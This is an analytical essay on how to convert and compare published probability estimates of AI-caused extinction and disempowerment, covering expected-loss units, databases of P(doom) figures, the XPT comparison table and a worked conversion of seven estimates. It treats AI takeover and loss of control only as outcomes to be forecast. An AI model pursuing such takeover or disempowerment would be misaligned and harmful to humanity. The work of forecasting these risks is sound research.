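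The value lost to extinction also depends on its cause. MacAskill and Trammell think that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. The future might then keep a good deal of its value, whereas AI systems that kept control of the Earth could prevent any such recovery. Nobody has evidence that would settle the value of an AI civilisation, so the only way to account for the objection in this unit is to give extinction a value above 0 and show how much the result changes. In the Christiano example, giving the mass-death outcome a value of 0.5 instead of 0 lowers L by 4.5 percentage points.

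### Dictatorships that might end

A dictatorship that might be temporary is hard to value. The standard approach is to average the values of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from Greaves, a regime has about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. If a future under the regime is worth 0.02 and a future after its fall is worth 0.8, the regime's expected value is (99% × 0.02) + (1% × 0.8), or about 0.03.

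The result depends heavily on the chance of escape. A commenter on Christiano's estimates imagined a 10% chance of utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years of tyranny, after which humanity gets another try. If every try has the same odds, utopia comes after an average of nine tyrannies, or 9,000 years. For a civilisation that lasts a million years and gains value evenly over time, this delay loses less than 1% of the total. A tyranny might therefore be worth 0.03 or 0.99, depending on a forecast about events centuries away.

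It's also unclear whose forecast to use. Greaves describes a regime that is permanent, though its subjects don't know this and reasonably hope to overthrow it. The expected value of the future is much higher on their evidence than on the true odds. She leans towards using the evidence available to whoever is judging, but doesn't regard the question as settled.

### When ordinary shortfalls outweigh catastrophe

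On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, making the surviving future ideal would gain 36 times as much value as eliminating existential catastrophe. Someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is may reasonably find expected loss (L) unhelpful, since an L of 92% could describe a world where everyone lives happily for millions of years.

MacAskill would say the unit should count losses that nobody living in the future would notice, because people overlook them. He is less confident about how to respond, and considers the difficulty of improving the future the strongest argument against his approach. Estimates of AI risk that use the unit can report losses from catastrophes separately from all other losses.

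Even then, people can't always multiply S and F from separate estimates. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%, which suggests that the expected value is 8%. Working through the two cases gives

50% × 98% × 19% + 50% × 62% × 1% ≈ 9.6%.

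Without any risk of catastrophe, the expected value of the future would be 10%. Eliminating the risk would add about 0.4 percentage points. This is a fifth of the 2 points calculated from the averages, because most catastrophes happen in the world whose future is worth less.

### The people alive today

The most widely appealing objection to L is that it hardly counts the deaths of people now alive. Suppose a disaster killed four billion people and civilisation recovered after a century. If the future lasts a million years and value builds up evenly, that century accounts for 0.01% of the total value. A 50% chance of this disaster would add only 0.005 percentage points to L.

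Many people would reject any unit with that result. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to the present generation matter and generally favour preventing catastrophes, but he leaves them out of his calculation. A reasonable fix is to report expected deaths separately. Christiano's 20% chance that most humans die, for example, implies expected deaths of at least 10% of humanity, or 800 million people.

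Some critics think adding a second number isn't enough. On some person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, it's unclear whether preventing future people from existing is a great loss. On views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, extinction might even be better than many futures in which humanity survives. Greaves points out that extinction is then a poor benchmark for other disasters, though people with these views would probably still regard a permanent dictatorship as catastrophic.

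Futures dominated by suffering get negative values, so their loss is greater than 100%. If a future is worth −5, a 1% chance of it adds 6 percentage points to L. A small probability of a future with a large negative value can therefore account for most of the estimate.

### Which estimates the unit can convert

Anyone can calculate L from published probabilities for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes by assigning a value to each outcome. Published figures for S and F convert directly to L, and threshold answers convert to a range. L is most useful for comparing people who agree on values but disagree about which outcomes to call doom.

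The probabilities and values used to calculate an expected loss, L, can't be recovered from L alone. An L of 31.9% could come from a 31.9% chance of extinction with an otherwise ideal future, or from certainty of a future worth 0.681. Converting estimates to L also doesn't remove differences in causes and time windows, because each probability in the sum still refers to its own causes and window. Christiano's 46% covers harm within ten years of powerful AI, so an L calculated from it includes later disasters only if the value assigned to the remaining 54% allows for them.

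A single published P(doom) can give only a lower limit on the expected loss of future value. If extinction is worth 0, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction by 2100 implies an expected loss of at least about 0.38%. If existential catastrophe in Ord's sense loses at least nine-tenths of the future's value, his 10% estimate implies an expected loss of at least 9%. Neither estimate sets an upper limit, because neither accounts for how good the other futures would be.

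## Databases and comparison tables of published estimates

Several people and groups have compiled published risk estimates. Nearly all convert the numbers to a common unit, but few address differences in outcome, cause and time window.

### The collections

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, nuclear war and AI. They graded the methods behind the claims on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use by small research groups and usefulness for policy. They didn't adjust the numbers for severity, so their review includes claims about extinction alongside claims about lesser catastrophes. They generally took each estimate to assume business as usual.

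The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes how a database grew out of this review. The original focus was on hazards, meaning events that could do existential harm, rather than on how likely they were to do it. Ord, for example, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. His figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war is the product, 0.1%. His estimates would therefore appear as 5% in a list of hazards and 0.1% in a list of existential risks.

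Michael Aird, then at the research group Convergence Analysis, combined the reviewed estimates with others in a public spreadsheet. Aird (2020) converted every estimate to a percentage and sorted them into separate sheets for unconditional estimates of existential risk, conditional estimates of existential risk, and estimates of less extreme outcomes. Each row lists the estimator, the year, the source and a description of the quantity estimated. Aird did not standardize the outcomes or time windows, and warned that most estimates within a category are not of exactly the same thing. For example, the AI rows include 10% estimates from both Ord and Christiano, but Christiano's is of how much a failure to align AI lowers the expected value of the future.

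In one copy of the spreadsheet, somebody has added columns that use the constant-hazard formula to convert the estimates of total risk, but not those of AI risk, to annual and 100-year figures. John Leslie's 30% chance of extinction over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century, and the eight estimates that could be converted have a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%. These averages mix different outcomes, since one of the eight is Martin Rees's 50% chance that present civilisation won't survive the century and another is a 0.2% annual risk of global catastrophe.

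AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's spreadsheet. It has 25 rows, all on AI, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and a column showing whether each figure is the person's latest best guess. The outcomes and conditions vary even within one person's rows. Adam Gleave put the chance that AI does significant harm at 60–70% without safety efforts, 30–40% with a median level of effort and 10–20% in the best case. The column for the latest figure is unreliable. AI Impacts marks Rohin Shah's 5% as current, but Aird had noted that Shah seemed to have raised it to about 9% in 2020.

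The best-known public lists are simpler. Each entry in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* has a name and a percentage. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, acknowledges that people define p(doom) differently and often give no time horizon. An older version of the list has short notes on what some figures mean. PauseAI's notes describe Buterin's figure as covering AI takeover specifically, and Hinton's as the chance of extinction within 30 years if nobody regulates AI. Wikipedia's list also has a notes column, but the note beside Amodei's 10–25% is only his job title.

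Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they think AI can be controlled from outside, and flags those who build or fund AI systems. It keeps ranges as ranges, but doesn't convert estimates to a common time window or definition.

### Aird's proposal to convert everything

Aird's slides for a ten-minute talk, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, list common problems, including relying on one or two sources, letting collections go out of date, giving weak sources the same weight as strong ones and using only arithmetic means. Another is combining estimates of different things, such as a 2100 deadline with a longer one, extinction with collapse, or a single nuclear detonation with a war that kills a million people.

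He proposed collecting every relevant estimate in a database that anyone could suggest additions to, then extrapolating from them to get many estimates of each of a few key quantities, such as the yearly probability of any nuclear conflict. The process and its assumptions would be transparent. He asked the audience whether the method was sensible and whether he should multiply probability distributions instead of single numbers.

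He also listed ways it could do harm. If the original guesses are poor, the converted ones will be too. Estimates that copy one another would make agreement look stronger than it is. Readers might anchor on the results, and outsiders might think the exercise was arrogant or that it endorsed the guesses of "random bloggers and cranks".

Aird did carry out the proposal for nuclear weapons. In its discussion of the XPT's nuclear forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute cites his 2021 median of 1.58% for the contribution of nuclear risk to total existential risk by 2100, which it describes as extrapolated. The institute compares this with 1% from the 2008 survey, 0.1% from Ord and 0.005% from Pamlin and Armstrong. Aird's median is the highest figure in the table, which also includes the XPT's own figures. It probably incorporates some of the other three estimates, since his earlier spreadsheet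 contained them all, so averaging the table would count those estimates twice.

Aird's main spreadsheet shows no sign that anyone did the same for AI. On the front sheet, last updated in May 2023, Aird gives his nuclear database as an example of the improvements this spreadsheet needs, and offers to review a better version if someone else makes one.

Converting estimates to the same time window achieves little if they still cover different outcomes. *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, converts eight estimates into annual and by-2100 probabilities. The by-2100 figures include 26.1% for a state detonating a weapon that kills at least one person, and 25.6% for a nuclear war that kills at least a million. All or nearly all such wars would also count as the first event, so the two sources clearly disagree about how dangerous nuclear weapons are, though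 a reader skimming the percentages would think they agreed.

### The XPT comparison table

Hadshar compares the XPT's forecasts with estimates from elsewhere and gives the end year for most of them. Every outside estimate for AI has a footnote on what it measures. The table below shows what those footnotes cover and omit.

| Outside estimate | Difference that the footnotes mention | What they omit |
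|---|---|---|
| **Beside AI extinction by 2100 (superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3%)** | | |
| Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI, by 2120 | He allows for a human response |
| Carlsmith, 5% by 2070 | Existential catastrophe | He counts only power-seeking AI, and later raised the figure |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 5% by 2100 | The AI must be "superintelligent" | The survey was informal and dates from 2008 |
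| Metaculus, 1.9% by 2100 | An AI failure cuts the population by over 95% | The date of the forecast |
| Fodor, 0.0005% by 2120 | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI | The figure is probably a slip for 0.05% |
| Future Fund, 5.8% by 2070 | Loss of control of AGI, inferred from other figures | 2070 is the deadline for AGI, not for the catastrophe |
| Future Fund's lower prize threshold, 1.4% by 2070 | The same | Nobody gave this as a forecast |
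| **Beside AI catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12%)** | | |
| Carlsmith, 14% by 2070 | The event is power-seeking that does, say, $1 trillion of damage | Nobody has to die |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 5% by 2100 | One billion deaths | Whether they must occur within five years |
| Metaculus, 3.99% by 2100 | An AI failure cuts the population by over 10% | Whether the fall must occur within five years |

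The footnotes explain the estimates' outcomes well but their conditions poorly. Ord's is the only estimate that Hadshar explicitly says isn't directly comparable with the XPT's. Among the extinction estimates, the closest match to the XPT's is the oldest, from Sandberg and Bostrom, which has the same outcome and deadline.

Most of the mismatches in the extinction half of the table also skew the comparison in one direction. Ord, Carlsmith, Metaculus and the Future Fund all used outcomes that are easier to meet than the XPT's, which raises their estimates. Carlsmith's earlier deadline lowers his. On balance, the table probably overstates how far the superforecasters were from the others.

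James Fodor's estimate, listed as 0.0005%, is the exception because it is far below the superforecasters'. Fodor wrote a critique of Ord's book in 2020, and Aird recorded his estimate as 0.05%. AI Impacts gives the same value as 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 0.0005% probably comes from someone copying the fraction and adding a percent sign. The superforecasters' estimate is 760 times the listed figure but less than eight times the corrected one. Fodor also considered only one route to catastrophe, and said he gave numbers mainly to illustrate how far he disagreed with Ord.

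The table also supports a misleading conclusion about the rankings. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters see AI as roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and nuclear weapons as roughly ten times as likely as natural causes, and that Ord agrees on these ratios. But Ord's own figures are 10% for AI, 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.01% for natural causes, which makes the risk from AI a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. In the superforecasters' figures for 2100, it is five times. Part of the twentyfold difference between these ratios may come from Ord's wider definition, which includes AI takeovers that leave people alive.

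### Arguments for and against such tables

In a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, Aird argued that estimates should be collected because people otherwise rely on a single source. For years that source was the 2008 survey, which he believed had influenced his choice of career. He expected Ord's numbers to replace it. He hoped a wide collection would "throw anchors in many directions", so that no one figure dominated. He also offered a blank version so that people could write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

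Collections can also expose errors. Fodor's misprint is easy to spot because two other collections recorded the same estimate.

The XPT shows how hard it is to avoid anchoring, though. According to a commenter on Hadshar's post, the organisers' background material listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results for AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant, who had estimated a 22% chance of extinction from AI, suspected that many others treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures as the pessimists' position and were reluctant to go higher. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's steps. These are anecdotes, and the superforecasters' median was far below 5%. But the tournament's results are not independent of the estimates Hadshar compares them with, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

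A commenter in the forum thread *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* argues that many published estimates concern events that might trigger a catastrophe, not extinction itself, and that people handle very uncertain numbers badly, especially in public debate. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish figures meant for allocating resources from those meant to raise awareness or justify more research. Figures of the second kind can be much rougher and are easy to misapply. Rowe and Beard add that policymakers and journalists often reduce a range to its midpoint or one of its ends. CSER advises against combining estimates without checking carefully how they might interact.

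That advice is right about averages. The seven outside figures in the extinction half of Hadshar's table have a mean of 4.2% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.1%. Neither is the probability of any particular event, and one of the seven is a prize threshold. Correcting a misplaced percent sign in Fodor's figure would double the geometric mean of odds to 2.2%, as large an effect as many real disagreements have. Hadshar rightly doesn't average the figures, and the table is useful as a footnoted index of who has said what.

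Better definitions wouldn't remove all the differences between estimates either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza. Both came from the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### What a usable record would need

For readers to be able to convert an estimate, its record needs the six fields that define the estimate's meaning, with "not stated" allowed so that nobody fills a gap by guessing. The record should also include the author's exact words, the date, any later revision and the number in its original form. Any converted figure belongs in a separate column with its formula. The deadline for AI's arrival should have its own column so that nobody confuses it with the deadline for the harm.

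Two entries from the existing collections would look something like this. The second is from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher.

| Field | Fodor, 2020 | Critch, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | AI permanently dominates humanity | Humanity does not survive |
| Causes counted | Unaligned AI, by one route | *Not stated* |
| Window | 100 years from 2020 | 50 years from 2023 |
| Deadline for AI's arrival | *Not stated* | *Not stated* |
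| Conditions | *Not stated* | *Not stated* |
| Respondents and method | One author, replying to Ord | One author |
| Average | Single figure | Single figure |
| Original number | 0.05% | 80% |
| Purpose | To illustrate a disagreement | *Not stated* |
| Estimates it responds to | Ord's 10% | *Not stated* |
| Related figures from the same person | *None listed* | Over 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI |

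The last row matters because a person's other answers are often the best basis for a conversion. AI Impacts reproduces an old breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who divided the century's possible outcomes into 13 scenarios. Rogue AI taking over or killing everyone accounts for 14%. Adding deliberate takeovers by people using AI brings the total to 18.2%, and adding futures in which people keep control but abuse animals or digital minds brings it to 25.2%. Extinction caused by AI accounts for only 1.2%. Anyone compiling a list with one number per person would have to choose among these figures, and so decide what Wildeford meant by doom.

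Such records take time to make and even more time to maintain. AI Impacts last edited its page in December 2023, when it was still labeled an early draft that might contain errors. Authors could save compilers most of the work by publishing the fields with each estimate.

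## A worked conversion of seven published estimates

Seven well-known estimates show how far these conversions can bring published numbers together. For all seven, the target question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by the end of 2100. This probability isn't conditional on anyone building advanced AI, and it includes any AI cause, from a misaligned system to a war that AI helped to start.

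Disempowerment here has a broad definition that includes AI systems ruling over people who live comfortably, a permanent dictatorship that depends on AI, and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The definition is broad partly for convenience, because this makes nearly every published endpoint a subset of the target outcome.

A disaster has an AI cause if it would not have happened without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers would exist with or without AI. People will therefore apply the rule differently, and two who expect the same disasters could give different answers to the target question.

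### Logical limits and borrowed factors

Some limits can be set without borrowing anyone else's judgement. Carlsmith's 5% covers fewer causes than the target question and has an earlier deadline, so he could not consistently have answered the target question with less than 5%. The XPT medians that Hadshar reports for AI-caused extinction by 2100 are minimums for the same reason.

The latest AI Impacts survey set no deadline, so its median of 10% is an upper bound on the probability by 2100, if respondents understood disempowerment as broadly as the target defines it. Ord's 10% could be too high or too low for the target, because it runs until 2120 but may leave out some causes. The Future Fund's and Christiano's figures must be combined with a probability that advanced AI arrives to be comparable with the target.

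Getting from a limit to a best guess takes multipliers, and three of them do most of the work:

- **From a 2070 deadline to 2100, about 1.6.** This assumes a constant hazard, which Carlsmith never claimed. The XPT experts' answers happen to support it. A straight line between their extinction figures for 2050 and 2100 gives 1.86% by 2070, and their 3% for 2100 is 1.6 times that. The same calculation with the superforecasters' extinction figures gives 2.2.
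- **From AI takeover to any irreversible harm, about 2.1.** This is Christiano's 46% for a ruined future divided by his 22% for takeover.
- **From mass death to any irreversible harm, about 2.3.** This is Christiano's 46% divided by his 20% chance that most humans die.

Two of the three multipliers therefore come from one person's guesses in 2023. Christiano wrote that only his 15% for takeover by AI that humans build was really related to his job. He advised people not to defer to that number, and "definitely" not to the others, including the 46%, the 22% and the 20%. His figures are useful mainly because so few people have published a full set.

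### The seven rows

| Estimate | Published figure | Low | High | How the low value arises | How the high value arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% by 2120 | 8% | 17% | Window shortened to 80 years | Low value × 2.1 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% by 2070 | 5% | 17% | Logical minimum | 5% × 1.6 × 2.1 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.4% | 0.9% | Logical minimum | 0.38% × 2.3 |
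| XPT experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 3% | 7% | Logical minimum | 3% × 2.3 |
| Future Fund, 2022 | 15%, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 19% | 60% chance of AGI by 2100, harm spread over 50 years | 60% × 15% × 2.1 |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% within ten years of powerful AI | 19% | 37% | 31% × 60% chance of arrival | 46% × 80% chance of arrival |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Median 10%, no deadline | 7% | 10% | Window shortened to 76 years | Logical maximum |

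Ord's range reflects uncertainty about what he meant by "unaligned". The low value applies if the word covers every AI cause, and the high value applies if it covers only takeover.

With Beckstead's arrival dates for AGI, the Future Fund's estimate converts to 9% by 2100 if the catastrophe follows AGI at once. The low value is 6.4%, which assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the 50 years after AGI arrives. The high value is 9% multiplied by 2.1 to include misuse and war, because the fund counted only loss of control. Both values assume that the 15% also applies to AGI that arrives after 2070.

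Christiano's row depends on other people's estimates of when AI will arrive. The low value multiplies Beckstead's 60% by 31%, which is Christiano's 46% minus the 15 percentage points he gave to other ways of ruining the future. It excludes those points because some of these outcomes, such as unwise commitments, might not count as disempowerment. The high value multiplies the full 46% by the 80% chance of AGI by 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey. If Christiano's 46% already allowed for the possibility that powerful AI never arrives, multiplying by an arrival probability counts that possibility twice, and the high value should be 46%.

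The products also include all ten years of possible harm after AI arrives in the 2090s, though some of those years fall after 2100. This makes the products too high by less than two percentage points.

The AI Impacts question is the closest to the target, so only its window needs converting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean answer by about a tenth in 2023. Reducing the latest median of 10% by the same proportion, and then shortening the window from 100 years to 76 at a constant hazard, gives 6.8%. Applying the same steps to the mean of 18.3% that Portfolio reports gives a range of 13% to 18%. The table uses the median because the XPT figures are medians too.

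SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, also gives a median of 10%, for a pooled set of 1,489 answers. The set includes answers to the question with the 100-year limit, which is a weak sign that the deadline makes little difference to the median.

### Which gaps close

Before the 2.1 multiplier, the converted figures for 2100 from Carlsmith, Ord and the Future Fund are close together, at 7.9%, 8.1% and 9.0%. This assumes that Carlsmith's risk continues at a constant rate and that the Future Fund's catastrophe follows AGI immediately. Comparison tables list the published figures as 5%, 10% and 5.8%, so most of the apparent disagreement came from their different deadlines. The result doesn't depend on the multiplier taken from Christiano, because multiplying all three figures by the same number leaves them just as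 close in relative terms.

The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because Carlsmith and Beckstead both wrote after Ord's book came out. The agreement also depends on using Carlsmith's original figure. His later "more than 10%" converts to more than 15.6% by 2100, and using it would make his row run from 10% to 33%.

The estimates from the XPT experts and the AI Impacts respondents also nearly meet, at 7%. The two groups may not disagree at all, because the wide confidence interval around the experts' median includes the respondents' whole range.

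The low end of Christiano's range matches the high end of the Future Fund's. Differences in scope can't fully explain the gap, because his 22% estimate for takeover alone becomes 13% to 18% when multiplied by the chance of arrival. That is still about one and a half to two times what Carlsmith, Ord and the Future Fund imply for misaligned AI. The difference is small for this subject, and smaller than the day-to-day variation Christiano reported in his own answers.

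The superforecasters' estimate remains well below all the others. Its high value of 0.9% is less than a third of the XPT experts' minimum and less than a fifth of Carlsmith's. Across all seven rows, the largest published figure was 121 times the smallest. After conversion, the largest high value is 42 times the smallest high value. Without the superforecasters, conversion reduces this ratio from 15 to about 5.

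Overlapping ranges show only that differences in definition are large enough to account for the gap between estimates, not that people agree. Two people whose ranges both run from about 5% to 17% might hold views at opposite ends, and only their own answers to the target question would show whether they do.

### Other people's factors

The multiplier for the superforecasters is the least reliable in the table. The 20% in Christiano's ratio is the chance that more than half of humanity dies, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is the chance that the population falls below 5,000. Applying the ratio to this rarer event makes the result too low.

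The superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for catastrophe covers too broad an outcome to start from. Multiplying it by 2.3 gives 4.9%. The death of more than half of humanity falls between the two XPT outcomes, so Christiano's ratio puts the superforecasters' converted estimate between 0.9% and 4.9%.

Other people's views on how often an AI disaster ends in extinction give different multipliers again. The table applies each to both XPT groups.

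| Whose judgement | Factor | Superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050 | At most 1.3 | At most 0.5% | At most 4% |
| Christiano, 46% and 20% | 2.3 | 0.9% | 7% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, about a quarter of AI takeovers end in extinction within 300 years | At least 4 | At least 1.5% | At least 12% |
| The listener who wrote about Buterin's interview, 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050 | At most 6 | At most 2.3% | At most 18% |
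| Peter Wildeford, 18.2% for any takeover or extinction and 1.2% for extinction | 15 | 5.8% | 46% |

Greenblatt's factor assumes that every AI extinction follows a takeover, which leaves out extinction through misuse. The other factors have mismatches in time window and outcome, so no factor is clearly the right one to use.

The superforecasters' figure varies more than tenfold depending on the conversion factor. Wildeford's factor would put it slightly above Carlsmith's minimum, but would also raise the experts' figure to 46%. Both groups answered the same question, so the same factor applies to both, and the experts' figure stays eight times higher.

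A larger multiplier might suit the superforecasters alone, because the XPT teams' point about survivors in remote places is a reason to doubt extinction but has little bearing on whether AI takes control of everyone else. The superforecasters' estimate would need a multiplier of about 8 to reach the experts' minimum, and 21 to reach the 7.9% that Carlsmith's original estimate implies for 2100.

The superforecasters whom Good Judgment recruited to estimate Carlsmith's six steps provide a check, because they answered a question about disempowerment. Their median for the whole chain was 1% by 2070. Extending the window to 2100 and multiplying by 2.1 gives 3.4%. The resulting range of 1% to 3.4% is entirely above the 0.4% to 0.9% in the main table, so the endpoint seems to explain part of the superforecasters' low position. However, their medians for the separate steps multiply to only 0.2%,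 which would give a high value of 0.7%. Either way, the superforecasters remain below Carlsmith's original 5%.

Carlsmith's row is sensitive to the choice of factor too. His 7.9% for 2100 covers only power-seeking AI, and the table multiplies it by Christiano's 2.1 to include other causes. Here is the same row with other people's views on how much those causes add:

| Whose judgement | Factor | Carlsmith's high value |
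|---|---|---|
| Wildeford, 18.2% for all takeovers and 14% for rogue AI | 1.3 | 10% |
| Clarke and colleagues' survey, half of the risk from misalignment | 2.0 | 16% |
| Christiano, 46% and 22% | 2.1 | 17% |
| The reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 10.6% and 2.6% | 4.1 | 32% |

The survey and Christiano agree closely, which gives some support to the 17%, but the reviewer's factor nearly doubles that figure. Changing the assumption about timing has a smaller effect. If Carlsmith's risk grew between 2070 and 2100 as the superforecasters' extinction figures do, the high value would be 23%. If he thought the danger would be over by 2070, the high value would be 10%.

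### Different answers to identical wording

Conversion can remove only the differences between questions, and forecasters can disagree widely even on the same question. In the XPT, whose individual answers are public, all 88 superforecasters were given the same question about AI extinction by 2100, with the same population threshold. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest was 100 billion times the lowest.

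The disagreement remains large even without the most extreme answers, which can make a group look more divided than it is. Among the superforecasters and AI experts together, leaving out seven people who answered zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, about 390,000 times as high. By comparison, converting Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 17%, which changes both the time window and the causes, multiplies it by about 3.3.

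Ratios exaggerate the disagreement at the bottom of the range. Someone who says one in a million and someone who says one in a billion differ by a factor of a thousand, yet both think AI extinction is too unlikely to worry about. Few people could justify choosing one of those numbers over the other. David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million, which would not have placed him among the most sceptical 10% of the superforecasters.

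The AI experts' answers have less of this problem. Apart from two outliers, the 29 experts were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a thousand to near certainty. People at opposite ends of that range would disagree about almost every decision concerning AI. The 15 general existential risk specialists were the most united group, but even their answers for 2100 varied by a factor of between ten and a hundred.

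The forecasters disagreed more about near dates than distant ones. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Converting the estimates to a 2030 deadline would therefore have produced a table with much less agreement than the one for 2100.

Forecasters may have read the same words differently, for instance on whether a terrorist's AI-designed virus counts. But that might change an answer by a factor of a few, not a hundred thousand. The superforecasters were also less divided about extinction from nuclear war, with answers clustered around one in a thousand. They used the same procedure for both risks, so the procedure can't fully explain the wider spread on AI.

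Respondents to the other surveys also disagreed widely. Answers to the 2023 AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk notes. In the latest survey, about half of the researchers gave less than 10% and 26% gave 25% or more, according to Portfolio.

The question in the survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security came closest to the target question, though it didn't name AI as the cause. One attendee complained that the guest list favoured people with similar ideas, but a quarter of the 59 respondents gave 14% or less and a quarter gave 50% or more. Apart from the superforecasters' and Christiano's, all the published estimates in the main table would convert to figures at or below the group's median answer.

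Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whether the high or low estimates are more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT participants' near-term forecasts and found no significant relationship among the experts between accuracy and long-term risk estimates. Experts who were worried about AI and those who were not made very similar predictions for the next few years. Among members of the public who took part, though, the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk.
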